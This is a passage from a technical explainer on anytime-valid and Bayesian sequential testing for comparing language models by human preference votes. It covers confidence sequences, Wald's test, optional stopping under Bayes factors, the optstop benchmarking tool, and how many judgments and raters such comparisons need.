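So far the bets have tested a single win rate, one half. The analyst can test any other candidate rate *m* by changing the odds so that the game is fair if the true rate is *m*. A gambler who believes the rate is *q* then multiplies the capital by *q*/*m* when B wins and by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *m*) when A wins. Spreading the starting money evenly over all values of *q* gives

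$$K_n(m)=\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{W}m^W(1-m)^L}.$$

For *m* = 1/2, this is the uniform mixture again.

The analyst plays all these games at once on the same judgments and discards every *m* for which the capital reaches 20. The remaining values form an interval. The true win rate is one of the candidates, and its game is fair, so the probability that the analyst ever discards it is at most 5%. The series of intervals is a 95% confidence sequence, meaning that with probability at least 95% all of the intervals contain the true rate. This guarantee holds even if the analyst stops when the interval excludes one half or is narrow enough.

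For 60 wins in 100, the capital is about 21 against *m* = 0.44 and about 11 against *m* = 0.45. At the upper end, the capital is about 13 against 0.74 and 27 against 0.75. The exact interval runs from 0.441 to 0.746. It is wider than the ordinary interval for a fixed sample, which runs from 0.50 to 0.70, because it allows for stopping at any time.

Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2020), in *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales*, prove that three guarantees are equivalent:

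- The probability of ever making an error is at most α.
- The probability of an error at a stopping time is at most α, for every stopping rule.
- The probability of an error is at most α even at a moment that the analyst picks afterwards by looking back over the record.

Therefore, even if a company quotes its model's win rate at its highest point, the confidence sequence's interval for that moment will contain the true rate with probability at least 95%. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't guarantee this.

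The method also works when raters give scores. Suppose each score $X_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and the analyst wants the average. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas use the capital

$$K_n(m)=\prod_{i=1}^n\bigl(1+\lambda_i(X_i-m)\bigr),$$

where each $\lambda_i$ depends only on earlier scores and is small enough that the capital cannot become negative. (For votes tested against one half, this λ is twice the fraction staked.) The analyst does not need to know how much the scores vary. Their recommended rule estimates the variance from past scores and bets more when they agree closely, which narrows the interval. If the early scores happen to agree by chance, the analyst may bet badly and end up with a wide interval, but the guarantee survives. The same formula can handle ties between models. If a tie counts as half a win, it leaves the capital against *m* = 1/2 unchanged.

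*Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (Kuchibhotla and Zheng, 2020) builds confidence sequences without mixtures, using a technique called stitching. Stitching divides the study into stretches, gives each a share of α, and applies to each a bound that holds throughout that stretch. The shares add up to no more than α, so the chance of an error anywhere is also at most α. Adding up the shares makes the intervals wider than necessary, because errors in neighbouring stretches tend to occur together. Kuchibhotla and Zheng compensate with a sharper bound for each stretch, and in their simulations the intervals are narrower than those from a confidence sequence based on mixtures.

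### From Ville and Wald to recent work

Ville introduced martingales to settle what it means for an event to have probability zero. He proved that an event has probability zero exactly when some betting strategy would turn a limited amount of money into infinite wealth if the event happened. According to Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, the statistician Abraham Wald knew of Ville's thesis when he developed sequential testing in the 1940s, although he proved his results from scratch.

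Wald's best-known method is the sequential probability ratio test. It compares two specific hypotheses by dividing the probability of the data under one by their probability under the other. To compare a win rate of 0.6 with a win rate of 0.5, the analyst multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for each win and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for each loss, the same factors as in the bet with λ = 0.2.

Wald added a lower threshold, so that the test can also end in favour of a tie. The analyst declares B better when the ratio reaches 20, accepts the tie when it falls to 0.05, and otherwise continues. The lower threshold works for the same reason as the upper one. If the true win rate is 0.6, the reciprocal of the ratio is the capital in a fair game, so the chance that the ratio ever falls to 0.05 is at most 5%.

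In Ramdas and Wang's simulations, this test stopped after an average of about 138 judgments for a tie and 139 for a win rate of 0.6, whereas a fixed-sample test with the same two error rates needs 280. Wald proved that no other test with error rates as low can have a smaller average sample size under either hypothesis. The test takes longest when the true win rate lies between the two hypotheses; at 0.55, the average was about 235 judgments.

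In Ramdas and Wang's example, B wins the fixed-sample test with 154 wins out of 280, which is surprisingly weak evidence. The gambler with λ = 0.2 would then have a capital of 0.96, slightly less than at the start. The verdict is legitimate because the threshold is calculated for exactly 280 judgments, but the data fit a tie slightly better than a win rate of 0.6.

Wald's test fixes its stopping rule in advance and ends in one of two decisions, whereas an e-process leaves the stopping rule open. In the late 1960s, Herbert Robbins and Donald Darling moved toward open stopping rules by introducing confidence sequences and "tests of power one". A test of power one never accepts the null hypothesis but is certain to reject it eventually if it is false. The uniform mixture is certain to reject eventually at any win rate other than one half, but the stake of 0.2 is not, since its capital shrinks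 at a win rate of 0.55.

These ideas remained a small specialty until about 2017, according to Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues. Interest then grew quickly, as researchers found general ways to test hypotheses that do not specify the full distribution of the data. One such hypothesis is that raters' average score is 0.7, with nothing assumed about how individual scores vary.

### Why every good method is a bet in disguise

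Ville's inequality shows that fair bets are sufficient for valid conclusions at any stopping time. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues prove that fair bets are also necessary for a method to be admissible, meaning that no other valid method always does at least as well and sometimes does better. When the null hypothesis fully specifies the distribution, such as independent judgments with a win rate of one half, every admissible e-process is a gambler's capital in a fair game, and every admissible sequential test declares a difference when such capital reaches 1/α.

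Any test with a chance of exactly α of ever rejecting a true null hypothesis can be expressed as a martingale. At each moment, the capital is the chance under the null hypothesis that the test will eventually reject, given the judgments so far, divided by α. It starts at 1 because that chance is initially α. It is a martingale because a forecast based on all the available data has no predictable tendency to rise or fall. When the test rejects, the chance becomes 1 and the capital reaches 1/α.

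Even a fixed-sample test fits this description. The test of 200 votes rejects a tie when the split is at least 115 to 85, and its false positive rate is about 4%. The corresponding gambler ends with either about 25 units or nothing. A gambler with nothing left cannot continue after an inconclusive result, however strong the later evidence, whereas one using an anytime-valid method keeps some money in reserve.

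The theorem does not identify the best bet, because that depends on the true margin. A method can also use a martingale even if its description never mentions martingales or gambling. When a hypothesis allows many distributions, there may be no useful game that is fair under all of them. An admissible method must then combine martingales for the individual distributions, as the test of practical equality does by taking the smallest capital.

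### The estimate is still biased

A confidence sequence makes a guarantee only about whether its interval contains the true win rate. The observed win rate still tends to exaggerate B's advantage when collection stops because B is ahead.

In the bet with λ = 0.2, the capital reaches 20 only if B has won at least 55% of the *n* judgments plus 7.4 more. An analyst who stops at that point will therefore observe a win rate of about 70% near 50 judgments, 63% near 100 and 59% near 200. The earliest possible stop is after 17 straight wins, when the reported rate is 100%. If B's true win rate is 55%, every study that declares B better will overstate that rate.

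Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest estimating the average as the value of *m* with the smallest capital against it, since the evidence against that value is weakest. But with the uniform mixture for votes, this value is *W*/*n*, the observed win rate, so the bias remains.

Several corrections exist, most of which require knowing the stopping rule. One is the median-unbiased estimate, which is as likely to be too high as too low. To calculate it, the analyst ranks every way the study could have ended and finds the true effect that would give a 50% chance of an ending at least as favourable as the observed one. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (2026) tests such a correction in simulated online experiments. For a true effect of 0.10 and daily batches of 100, the correction reduces the median bias from 0.0138 to 0.0003. With daily batches of 2,500, it changes the bias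 from +0.011 to −0.012, and for a true effect of 0.15 it increases the bias from +0.002 to +0.015. The correction assumes that information arrives almost continuously, which is far from true with a few large batches. Developers who buy judgments weekly should therefore calculate the correction for their actual batches.

Medical statisticians have more experience with these adjustments. *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features* (2026) explains that the average bias over all trials is usually small, but the bias can be large in trials that stopped early because the treatment appeared to work. Adjusting for early stopping reduces the bias in these trials but does not eliminate it, and makes the estimate more variable. The adjusted estimate can even suggest that the treatment has no benefit. Regulators recommend that researchers consider such adjustments.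 The paper also cites a finding that early stopping has a negligible effect on estimates if a well-designed trial first collects at least half of the planned information. This is a good reason to set a substantial minimum number of judgments.

*Let Them Peek* (2026), a paper on online experiments with planned looks at the data, recommends either an estimate that accounts for the stopping threshold or Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls the result towards no difference. For votes, a simple form of shrinkage adds imaginary judgments. If B won 66 of 100 judgments, adding 50 wins for each model reduces the estimate from 66% to 58%. The reduction depends on how many the analyst adds. The paper also warns that experimenters often keep collecting past the planned stopping point to check an early result. A correction based on the planned rule then no longer matches what they did, but a confidence sequence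 remains valid because its guarantee doesn't depend on the stopping rule.

A developer who needs an accurate win rate can avoid these complications by collecting a fixed number of new judgments after stopping and estimating the rate from those alone. The old results cannot bias this estimate, but it needs as many judgments as any other fixed sample to reach the same precision, about 100 for an interval of ±0.10.

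If the developer does not buy new judgments, the report should give both the observed win rate, marked as uncorrected, and the interval from the confidence sequence. It should also say how the analyst chose the bets before collection began and why collection ended. For example, an analyst using the uniform mixture could stop after 100 judgments with 66 wins for B, when the capital first reaches 20. The report would give an observed win rate of 66%, a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.80 from the confidence sequence, and a note that collection stopped because B was ahead. The lower limit is barely above one half, so the data support the claim that B is better much more strongly than the claim that it wins two-thirds of the time.

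## Does a Bayesian analysis make the stopping rule irrelevant?

A confidence sequence lets an analyst stop at any time but makes the intervals wider. Many Bayesian statisticians consider the extra width unnecessary, because in their view the reason for stopping does not affect what can be inferred from the votes. A Bayesian analyst begins with a prior, a probability distribution for B's win rate that describes what the analyst believed before seeing any votes. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the votes to give the posterior, the distribution of the win rate given the data. A range that holds 95% of the posterior probability is a 95% credible interval.

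### Why the posterior is the same

Suppose two analysts have the same 100 judgments, of which B won 60. Both started from a uniform prior, which treats all win rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The first analyst planned to buy exactly 100 judgments. The second planned to check after every batch of 50 and stop as soon as the 95% credible interval excluded one half. B won 30 of the first 50 judgments and the interval still included one half, so the second analyst bought another batch and then stopped.

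If the true win rate is *p*, the probability of the recorded sequence of votes is $p^{60}(1-p)^{40}$. The second analyst must multiply this by the probability that the rule says to continue after 50 votes and stop after 100, given these votes. But that probability is 1 for every value of *p*, because the rule uses only the votes themselves. Both analysts therefore get the same posterior,

$$\frac{p^{60}(1-p)^{40}}{\int_0^1 q^{60}(1-q)^{40}\,dq}.$$

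It gives a probability of 97.7% that B is better, and a 95% credible interval from 0.50 to 0.69.

The stopping rule principle holds that conclusions from data should never depend on the stopping rule. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, trace it to the statistician George Barnard in the late 1940s. P-values violate the principle. If B wins 60 of 100 votes and A wins the last one, the p-value depends on when the collection was planned to stop. It is the probability of 60 or more wins for B if each were equally likely to win any vote, which is 0.028 if the plan was to collect 100 votes and 0.022 if the plan was to stop at A's 40th win. The same votes give different p-values because the two plans allow different sets of outcomes that did not happen.

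The principle applies only if the decision to stop carries no information about the win rate beyond the recorded votes. If a manager ends collection because several raters complained privately about B's answers, those complaints are evidence too, and an analysis of the votes alone leaves them out.

### What happens to coverage

Frequentist statisticians judge a method by how often it errs over repeated studies, so the stopping rule matters to them. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* (2016) accepts that a Bayesian calculation can leave out the stopping rule, but says that for a frequentist, leaving it out is "really no better than making up data".

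Suppose the two models are exactly equal, and the second analyst will buy up to four batches. The final 95% credible interval wrongly excludes one half in about 14% of studies, compared with about 6% for an analyst who always buys all 200 judgments. With no limit on the number of batches, the second analyst is certain to make this error eventually, for the same reason that someone who keeps checking p-values indefinitely will always find a significant difference.

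Bayesians reply that the interval does have 95% coverage, on average over the prior. If each true win rate were drawn from the uniform distribution, 95% of the final intervals would contain the true rate under any stopping rule. Both sides are correct, because the frequentist averages over repeated studies with the same win rate, while the Bayesian also averages over different win rates.

The Bayesian average is useful only if the prior resembles the comparisons the developer makes. A uniform prior assigns a probability of zero to exact ties and only 4% to win rates between 0.48 and 0.52. A developer who compares successive versions of one model will see win rates that close far more often.

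A different prior can change the conclusion. Suppose the analyst gives an exact tie a probability of one half and spreads the other half evenly over all win rates. After 60 wins in 100, the probability of a tie is 52%, and the probability that B is better is 47%. Neither this result nor the earlier 97.7% depends on the stopping rule, but whether 60 wins are a reason to stop depends on the prior.

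### Why some Bayes factors are also e-processes

The prior with weight on a tie protects against false positives through the Bayes factor. This is the probability of the data under the alternative, averaged over its prior, divided by their probability under the null hypothesis. For a tie against a uniform prior, it is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q^W(1-q)^{n-W}\,dq}{(1/2)^n}=\frac{2^n}{(n+1)\binom{n}{W}},$$

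which is exactly the capital of the gambler who spreads the starting money evenly over all stakes.

The identity holds more generally. Let $P_0(x)$ be the probability of a sequence of votes *x* if the models are tied, and $P_1(x)$ its average probability under the alternative. For any stopping rule that is certain to end, the expected Bayes factor in a tie is the sum over all sequences at which collection can stop,

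$$\sum_x P_0(x)\,\frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)}=\sum_x P_1(x)\le 1.$$

A Bayes factor against a fully specified null hypothesis is an e-process, whatever prior the analyst chose for the alternative. If the null is true, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the Bayes factor ever reaches 20 to at most 5%. An unrealistic prior makes real differences harder to detect, but it cannot raise the false positive rate above 5%.

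This argument fails if the null hypothesis contains an unknown quantity. For example, the null hypothesis might be that expert and non-expert raters prefer B equally often, without specifying how often. The Bayes factor then needs a prior for the shared win rate. Hendriksen and colleagues show that this Bayes factor controls the false positive rate only on average over that prior, and the rate may be higher at particular win rates. An e-process must control the false positive rate at every possible win rate.

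The two kinds of interval are linked in a similar way. With a uniform prior, the confidence sequence includes every win rate whose posterior density is more than one-twentieth of its prior density. For 60 wins in 100, that gives 0.44 to 0.75. The credible interval includes only the central 95% of the posterior probability, so it is narrower and has no coverage guarantee at a fixed win rate.

### Which priors keep which guarantee

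Psychologists have argued about this because many of them adopted Bayes factors to avoid the problems of p-values. In 2014, Jeffrey Rouder published simulations to support the claim that optional stopping, or looking at results to decide whether to continue, is no problem for Bayesians. He checked whether the reported odds were calibrated. If they are, and the two hypotheses started out equally likely, then among studies with odds of ten to one for a difference, a difference exists ten times as often as not. The odds were calibrated even when simulated researchers stopped as soon as they reached ten to one either way.

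However, for each simulated study with a real difference, Rouder drew the size of that difference from the prior. De Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*, object that most analysts use priors chosen for convenience, which do not describe the differences they expect to find. Their 2018 preprint, *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, repeats the simulation with a fixed difference. The reported odds were somewhat wrong with a fixed sample size and much further off with early stopping. Studies that stopped early reported odds that were too high.

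For example, suppose half of a developer's comparisons are ties, where B's win rate is 0.5, and B's win rate is 0.55 in the rest. The analyst uses a uniform prior for the alternative and stops when the Bayes factor reaches 10. If B wins the first seven votes, the Bayes factor is 16 and the analyst stops. But seven straight wins are only $1.1^7$, or about 1.9, times as likely with a win rate of 0.55 as with a tie. The analyst reports odds of 16 to 1 when the correct odds are about 2 to 1. An analyst with a fixed sample of seven votes would report the same wrong odds, but one with a fixed sample of 200 would collect more evidence, which could correct them.

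De Heide and Grünwald sort default priors into three types, whose guarantees under early stopping are:

| Prior | Posterior odds independent of stopping rule | Calibrated on average over the prior | Calibrated at a fixed true value | False positive rate controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 0: a special prior for certain unknowns that both hypotheses share, such as how widely scores vary | Yes | Yes | Yes, for that unknown | Yes, if the null hypothesis has no other unknowns |
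| Type I: a fixed default prior for the size of the difference | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if the null hypothesis is fully specified or has only type 0 priors |
| Type II: a prior that depends on the design or the data | No | Often undefined | No | Depends on the test |

The type 0 guarantees also hold only for certain stopping rules. For scores with unknown spread, Hendriksen and colleagues allow stopping when the Bayes factor reaches 20, but not when the sum of the squared scores reaches 20, because that sum changes with the units of measurement.

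Jeffreys' prior, a standard default for a win rate, has both of the problems that concern de Heide and Grünwald. First, few people comparing two language models would believe it, because it makes a win rate within 0.01 of 0 or 1 ten times as probable as one between 0.49 and 0.51. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who use this prior whether they would bet at the odds it implies, and most refused. Second, its general definition depends on the stopping rule. If B wins 60 of 100 votes, the posterior average is 0.599 if the analyst planned to collect 100 votes and 0.597 if the analyst planned to stop at B's 60th win. The difference is trivial here, but it means that a Bayesian analysis with a default prior may not satisfy the stopping rule principle.

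### optstop: stopping when a score is precise

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released optstop, a Bayesian stopping tool for benchmarks in which a model attempts a fixed set of items, usually several times each. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes two stopping criteria. The main one is that the credible interval (97% by default) for the model's average score becomes narrower than a chosen width. A width of 0.05 means a precision of about ±2.5 percentage points. The fallback is that the interval has almost stopped shrinking. The tool applies these criteria to the whole benchmark and to single items, so it can stop repeating an item whose result is already clear.

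The fallback limits what one can conclude from the fact that a run stopped. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a noisy estimate runs to its full planned budget. But in Pilditch's test with loosened settings, all nine runs ended through the fallback, after similar numbers of trials whether the target width was 0.05 or 0.005. Anyone who reports a result from optstop should therefore say which criterion ended the run.

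Early stopping is most dangerous when a model rarely succeeds, since a short run may contain no successes. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, and makes the fallback five times stricter. Pilditch tested these adjustments on synthetic data with a success rate of about 0.65%. The run stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7% without them, but continued to 910 trials with an estimate of 0.8% when they were applied. However, the test applied them to any estimate below 10%. The default threshold is 1%, so the default settings might not have prevented the run from stopping early at 2.7%.

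The main validation covered nine settings, which combined three kinds of score (right or wrong, a rating from 0 to 10, and a continuous score) with low, medium and high performance. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Pilditch ran nearly all 2,000 planned trials in each setting, then compared the full result with the result at the point where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. The score there differed from the full-run score by 0.006 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by at most 0.022. No setting had a success rate near 1%, so the extra caution never took effect.

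These results come from scoring model outputs, with no rater votes. The right-or-wrong analysis could handle votes if a win for B counted as a success and each prompt as an item, but the savings might not be the same. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o was right about half the time, and optstop would have stopped after 815 of 1,980 trials. For a win rate near one half, a 97% interval of width 0.05 requires about 1,900 independent votes. The benchmark probably needed fewer trials because GPT-4o tended to give the same answer each time it saw a question, so a few repetitions were enough to estimate its accuracy on most of them. A developer who collects one vote on each of many prompts would not get this saving. The percentage saved also depends on how many trials were planned. If the plan had been 1,000, stopping at 815 would have saved less than a fifth.

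### What optstop assumes, and whether its intervals cover

Pilditch requires observations to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same results is equally probable, and asks users to present items in random order. If a developer put all the coding prompts first and B was unusually good at coding, the interval could become narrow around a win rate that is too high for the other prompts. AISI's evaluation software can shuffle items, but does not by default. For the 0-to-10 ratings, optstop would have saved 57% to 92% of trials in the original runs, but saved 96% to 97% when Pilditch replayed the data in shuffled orders.

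For single right-or-wrong items, optstop also uses a prior that leans towards the success rate observed so far, so the same results count twice. Pilditch acknowledges that the stopping rule principle does not strictly apply to a prior that depends on the data, but argues that the prior's influence soon fades. The numbers support this. After ten successes in ten trials, the estimate is 0.956, compared with 0.955 under Jeffreys' prior. The decision to end the whole run uses fixed priors, so the data-dependent prior is not the main weakness.

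That weakness is coverage, meaning whether the intervals contain the true value at the stated rate. Pilditch replayed each of the nine datasets in 15 different orders. For the right-or-wrong and continuous scores, the interval at stopping contained the full-run score in all 90 replays. For the 0-to-10 ratings, it did so in only 13 of 45. Pilditch attributes this to a mismatch, because the interval describes the most common rating while the full-run score is an average. The 90 successes are weak evidence of coverage, because they come from only six datasets and the full-run score is an estimate that includes the trials that produced the interval. Pilditch says that they do not establish coverage.

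In a separate simulation with known true values, nominal 94% intervals contained the true average only about 80% of the time. These simulations used fixed samples, so early stopping was not the cause. A likely explanation is that the interval describes the model's average over the items tested, while the simulation compared it with the average over all items that could have been drawn. In this design, the selection of items and the randomness of the answers contribute equally to the error. An interval that allows only for the randomness of the answers should contain the true average about 82% of the time, close to what Pilditch found. A developer who collects many votes on a few prompts could make the same mistake.

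### Stopping when the leader is good enough

A developer choosing among many options may not need a precise score for any of them. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, study a rule that stops when the current leader is probably close enough to the best. One person compares alternatives in pairs and says how many times better one is than the other. After each answer, the analyst calculates, for every rival, the posterior probability that the leader's score is more than 5% below that rival's. Collection stops when these probabilities add up to 10% or less,

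$$\sum_{j\ne \ell} P(w_\ell<0.95\,w_j\mid\text{data})\le 0.10,$$

where $w_\ell$ is the leader's score and $w_j$ the score of rival *j*. The sum is at least as large as the probability that any rival is that much better, so the rule is cautious if the model is right. Collection also ends at a cap of two extra questions per alternative.

Simulations reported in November 2026 tested the rule with 11 and 15 alternatives and three levels of noise in the answers. The rule ended 28% to 70% of runs before the cap. The leader missed the 5% tolerance in 0.1% to 9.5% of those runs, depending on the scenario, so every observed rate was within the nominal 10% limit. The highest rate came from the scenario with 15 alternatives and the noisiest answers, and its 95% confidence interval extends to 13.5%. The other runs reached the cap without meeting the criterion, so the 10% limit does not apply to them.

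The result depended on the prior for the noise. When the analyst assumed more consistent answers than the simulated person gave, the rule stopped too soon, and 17.1% to 17.7% of the stopped runs in the noisiest scenarios missed the tolerance. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek therefore call the 10% a statement about the posterior, not a guaranteed frequency. All the answers in their study were simulated, and they were ratios, which carry more information than votes. A developer collecting votes would need a different model of the answers and a new check of the error rate.

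### What each side can claim

If B wins 60 of 100 votes, a Bayesian analyst who assumes a uniform prior and independent votes can say that B is better with probability 97.7%, and that this probability would be the same under any stopping rule based on the votes. The analyst cannot say that, whatever the true win rate is, the credible interval would contain it in 95% of repeated studies. An analyst using a confidence sequence can make that claim, but cannot say that the particular interval from 0.44 to 0.75 has a 95% probability of containing the true rate.

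Hendriksen and colleagues suggest choosing between posterior odds and error guarantees according to the stakes. In exploratory work, such as deciding which of several model versions deserves more attention, posterior odds that don't depend on the stopping rule may be enough. For a decision with serious consequences, they expect most researchers to want error guarantees that don't depend on an imperfect prior. A developer who wants to announce that B is better can have both by waiting until the Bayes factor against a tie reaches 20. If a tie and a difference were equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability of a tie is then below 5%. If the models are equal, the Bayes factor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

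For other Bayesian rules, the developer can simulate the planned procedure at several fixed win rates, including one half, and adjust the threshold until the error rates are acceptable. De Heide and Grünwald describe a study in which Felix Schönbrodt and colleagues did this for a common test of averages. The study's rule reached the desired error rates with considerably fewer observations on average than the standard fixed-sample test.

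## How many human judgments are needed, and how many can early stopping save?

How many judgments early stopping saves depends on the size of the fixed sample the analyst would otherwise have collected. To calculate that size, the analyst must choose the smallest real difference the study should detect and the probability of detecting it, which statisticians call the study's power.

### The size of a fixed sample

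Suppose B's true win rate is 1/2 + δ and the analyst buys *n* judgments. Across repeated studies, the observed win rate varies around the true one with a standard deviation of about $1/(2\sqrt n)$, as long as the true rate is not far from one half. A test at α = 0.05 declares a difference when the observed rate is more than 1.96 standard deviations from one half. A normally distributed quantity falls more than 1.28 standard deviations below its average 10% of the time. For 90% power, the true win rate must therefore be 1.96 + 1.28 standard deviations above one half:

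$$\delta=\frac{1.96+1.28}{2\sqrt n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\frac{(1.96+1.28)^2}{4\delta^2}\approx\frac{2.63}{\delta^2}.$$

Lee applies this formula to a win rate of 0.56. The margin is 0.06, and 2.63/0.0036 is about 731 judgments. Halving the margin quadruples the requirement:

| Win rate | Margin δ | Judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 263 |
| 0.56 | 0.06 | 731 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 1,052 |
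| 0.52 | 0.02 | 6,575 |
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 26,300 |

The last row corresponds to the gap between first and second place on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026.

These totals exclude ties. In Lee's Arena data, raters declared a tie in about 21% of judgments between closely matched models, so getting 731 judgments that pick a winner would require collecting about 930.

Lee suggests estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments, and the 0.56 in the example comes from a pilot of 50. However, a pilot of that size has a 95% interval of about ±0.14, so the true win rate could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.70. At 0.70 the study would need 66 judgments, and the number grows without limit as the win rate approaches 0.50. A pilot can reveal a very large difference, but it's a poor basis for planning a close comparison. It is safer to start from the smallest margin that would change the developer's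 decision. If replacing A is worthwhile only when B wins at least 55% of the time, the study needs about 1,050 judgments regardless of the pilot result.

### How close real comparisons are

Lee analysed 34 pairs of models from Arena, each with at least 200 decisive judgments. Most were easy to tell apart, with a median margin of 0.32, which takes 26 judgments to detect. But six pairs (18%) had margins of 0.10 or less. Their median margin was 0.072, which takes 506 judgments to detect. The votes come from a dataset published in 2023, and pairs with a clear winner may have attracted more votes, so the share of close pairs could be quite different among today's leading models.

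Lee also examined 15 pairs from MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of prompts and explicit criteria for raters. Three of them had margins of 0.10 or less, and their median margin was 0.037, which requires 1,878 judgments. The evidence is mixed for Lee's conclusion that MT-Bench makes differences easier to detect. In samples of 50 judgments per pair, the median difference was 6.6 standard errors on MT-Bench and 3.9 on Arena. But among the well-sampled pairs, the median margin was slightly smaller on MT-Bench (0.285) than on Arena (0.321). With so few pairs, the 95% interval for the MT-Bench median runs from 0.18 to 0.40, so either set could have the larger margins.

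Lee's explanation is that results vary less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench (variance 0.066) than on Arena (0.102). But almost every Arena prompt in the data has only one judgment per pair of models, so the Arena figure also includes disagreement among raters. Lee counts that disagreement separately for MT-Bench, at 0.015. Adding it to the MT-Bench figure reduces the ratio between the two variances from about 1.5 to about 1.3.

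### Why choosing prompts cleverly rarely helps

Lee shows that a developer cannot reduce the number of judgments needed by concentrating them on particular kinds of prompts if B's margin is the same on every kind. When B's win rate is near one half, the evidence from one judgment is proportional to the square of the margin on that kind of prompt. If every margin is δ, *N* judgments therefore provide evidence proportional to $N\delta^2$, however the developer divides them.

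Lee's theorem extends this to a developer who doesn't know where the margins are. Let prompt type *i* make up a share $w_i$ of all prompts and receive $N_i$ of the *N* judgments. In the worst case, the models differ only on the type with the lowest ratio $N_i/w_i$, which has the fewest judgments relative to its share. This lowest ratio is *N* if every type gets judgments in proportion to its share, and less than *N* under any other division. Up to a constant factor, no strategy has a better worst case than proportional sampling, which a developer gets on average by drawing prompts at random.

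Fewer judgments are needed if the difference is concentrated in a few types of prompt and the developer can find them. Suppose there are ten equally common types, and B has a margin of 0.20 on coding prompts and none on the others. Its overall margin is 0.02, which takes 6,575 randomly chosen prompts to detect. If the developer tested only coding prompts, 66 judgments would be enough to detect the margin there.

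Lee tested a two-stage procedure that screens all types with a few judgments each and then spends the rest on the most promising ones. In replays of recorded votes, it did not improve average power on Arena. On MT-Bench, it raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1%, with most of the gain in a few pairs. The procedure can establish that B is better at coding, for example, but not which model users will prefer overall. To learn that, a developer must still weight the types by how often users ask about them.

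### When no winner emerges

Suppose B's true win rate is 0.55, a margin of 0.05 over an even split. If the analyst collects 200 judgments, the test has only about a 26% chance of detecting the difference. Lee recommends reporting the smallest margin that a study could reliably detect. For 90% power with $n$ judgments, this is $1.62/\sqrt n$, or 0.115 with 200 judgments and 0.05 with about 1,050. Readers can then see that the 200-judgment study had little chance of detecting a margin of 0.05.

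To show that two models are practically equal, the analyst must first choose a range of win rates that counts as equal, such as 0.45 to 0.55, because no sample can demonstrate exact equality. Collection can stop for equivalence once the whole confidence interval for the win rate lies inside that range. If the models are exactly tied, a fixed sample needs about 1,300 judgments for a 90% chance that its 95% interval falls inside the range. Showing practical equality can take more judgments than detecting a win rate of 0.55. Checking repeatedly for equivalence requires a confidence sequence or another interval that allows for repeated looks.

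Stopping for futility means giving up because the study will probably not find a difference. If the analyst keeps the same threshold for declaring a winner, giving up early cannot increase false positives, but it does reduce power. For example, if an analyst plans for 1,050 judgments, enough to detect a margin of 0.05, and abandons the study when the p-value is above 0.5 after the first 350, about 11% of studies will end at that point even though the margin really is 0.05. This loss may be acceptable if the money saved goes to more promising comparisons. The report should then say that the analyst gave up, and should not call the models equivalent, because they may still differ.

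### Several raters on one comparison

The calculations so far use a new prompt for every judgment. A developer who wants to know which of two particular answers people prefer can instead show the same pair to one rater after another. The null hypothesis is then that raters in general are evenly divided over this pair.

With the uniform mixture, which spreads the starting capital over all stakes, *n* raters who all agree produce a capital of

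$$\frac{2^n}{n+1}.$$

At α = 0.05 the threshold is 20. Seven unanimous raters give 128/8 = 16, which is too low, but eight give 256/9 ≈ 28.4, which is enough. Reaching the threshold takes 12 raters if one dissents and 16 if two do. If the raters keep splitting 60 to 40, it takes about 280.

Six unanimous votes would be significant in an ordinary test planned for exactly six raters, with a p-value of 0.031. The mixture requires eight because it allows a check after every vote and lets the analyst continue after a dissenting vote. The 5% limit applies to each pair separately. If a developer tests 1,000 pairs on which raters are evenly divided, up to 50 on average will falsely show a preference.

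For measuring a model's overall win rate, repeated judgments are usually a poor use of money. Let $q_i$ be the probability that a random rater prefers B on prompt *i*. If the developer draws prompts at random and gets *k* judgments on each, for a total of *n*, the variance of the observed win rate is

$$\frac{k\,\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of $q_i$ across prompts and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average of $q_i(1-q_i)$, which measures disagreement among raters on the same prompt. For a given *n*, the variance is smallest at *k* = 1, unless B does equally well on every prompt, when *k* makes no difference.

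Suppose raters prefer B 80% of the time on half the prompts and 30% of the time on the others, for an overall win rate of 0.55. Then 1,000 judgments, with five raters on each of 200 prompts, estimate the win rate only as precisely as about 500 judgments on separate prompts. A second rater per prompt becomes worthwhile if new prompts are expensive. If preparing a new prompt costs as much as collecting a judgment, the best choice in this example is two raters per prompt.

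*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) is a crowdsourced study of explanations for what individual neurons in a network respond to. The study estimated the error for different numbers of raters per input and found that one or two was best for most budgets. It used two raters for each of 90 inputs, at a cost of about $0.70 per explanation.

Some evaluations need many raters per item because they aim to match how opinion divides on each item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons of two models against human ratings. Adding items was better when the measure was which model came closer on more items, but adding raters was better when it was the average size of the models' errors. With the second measure, a significant result required at least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000 items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through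 Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that even more raters are needed when the analysis accounts for each rater's habits across items, which raised the best number per item from 40 to 100 for one dataset.

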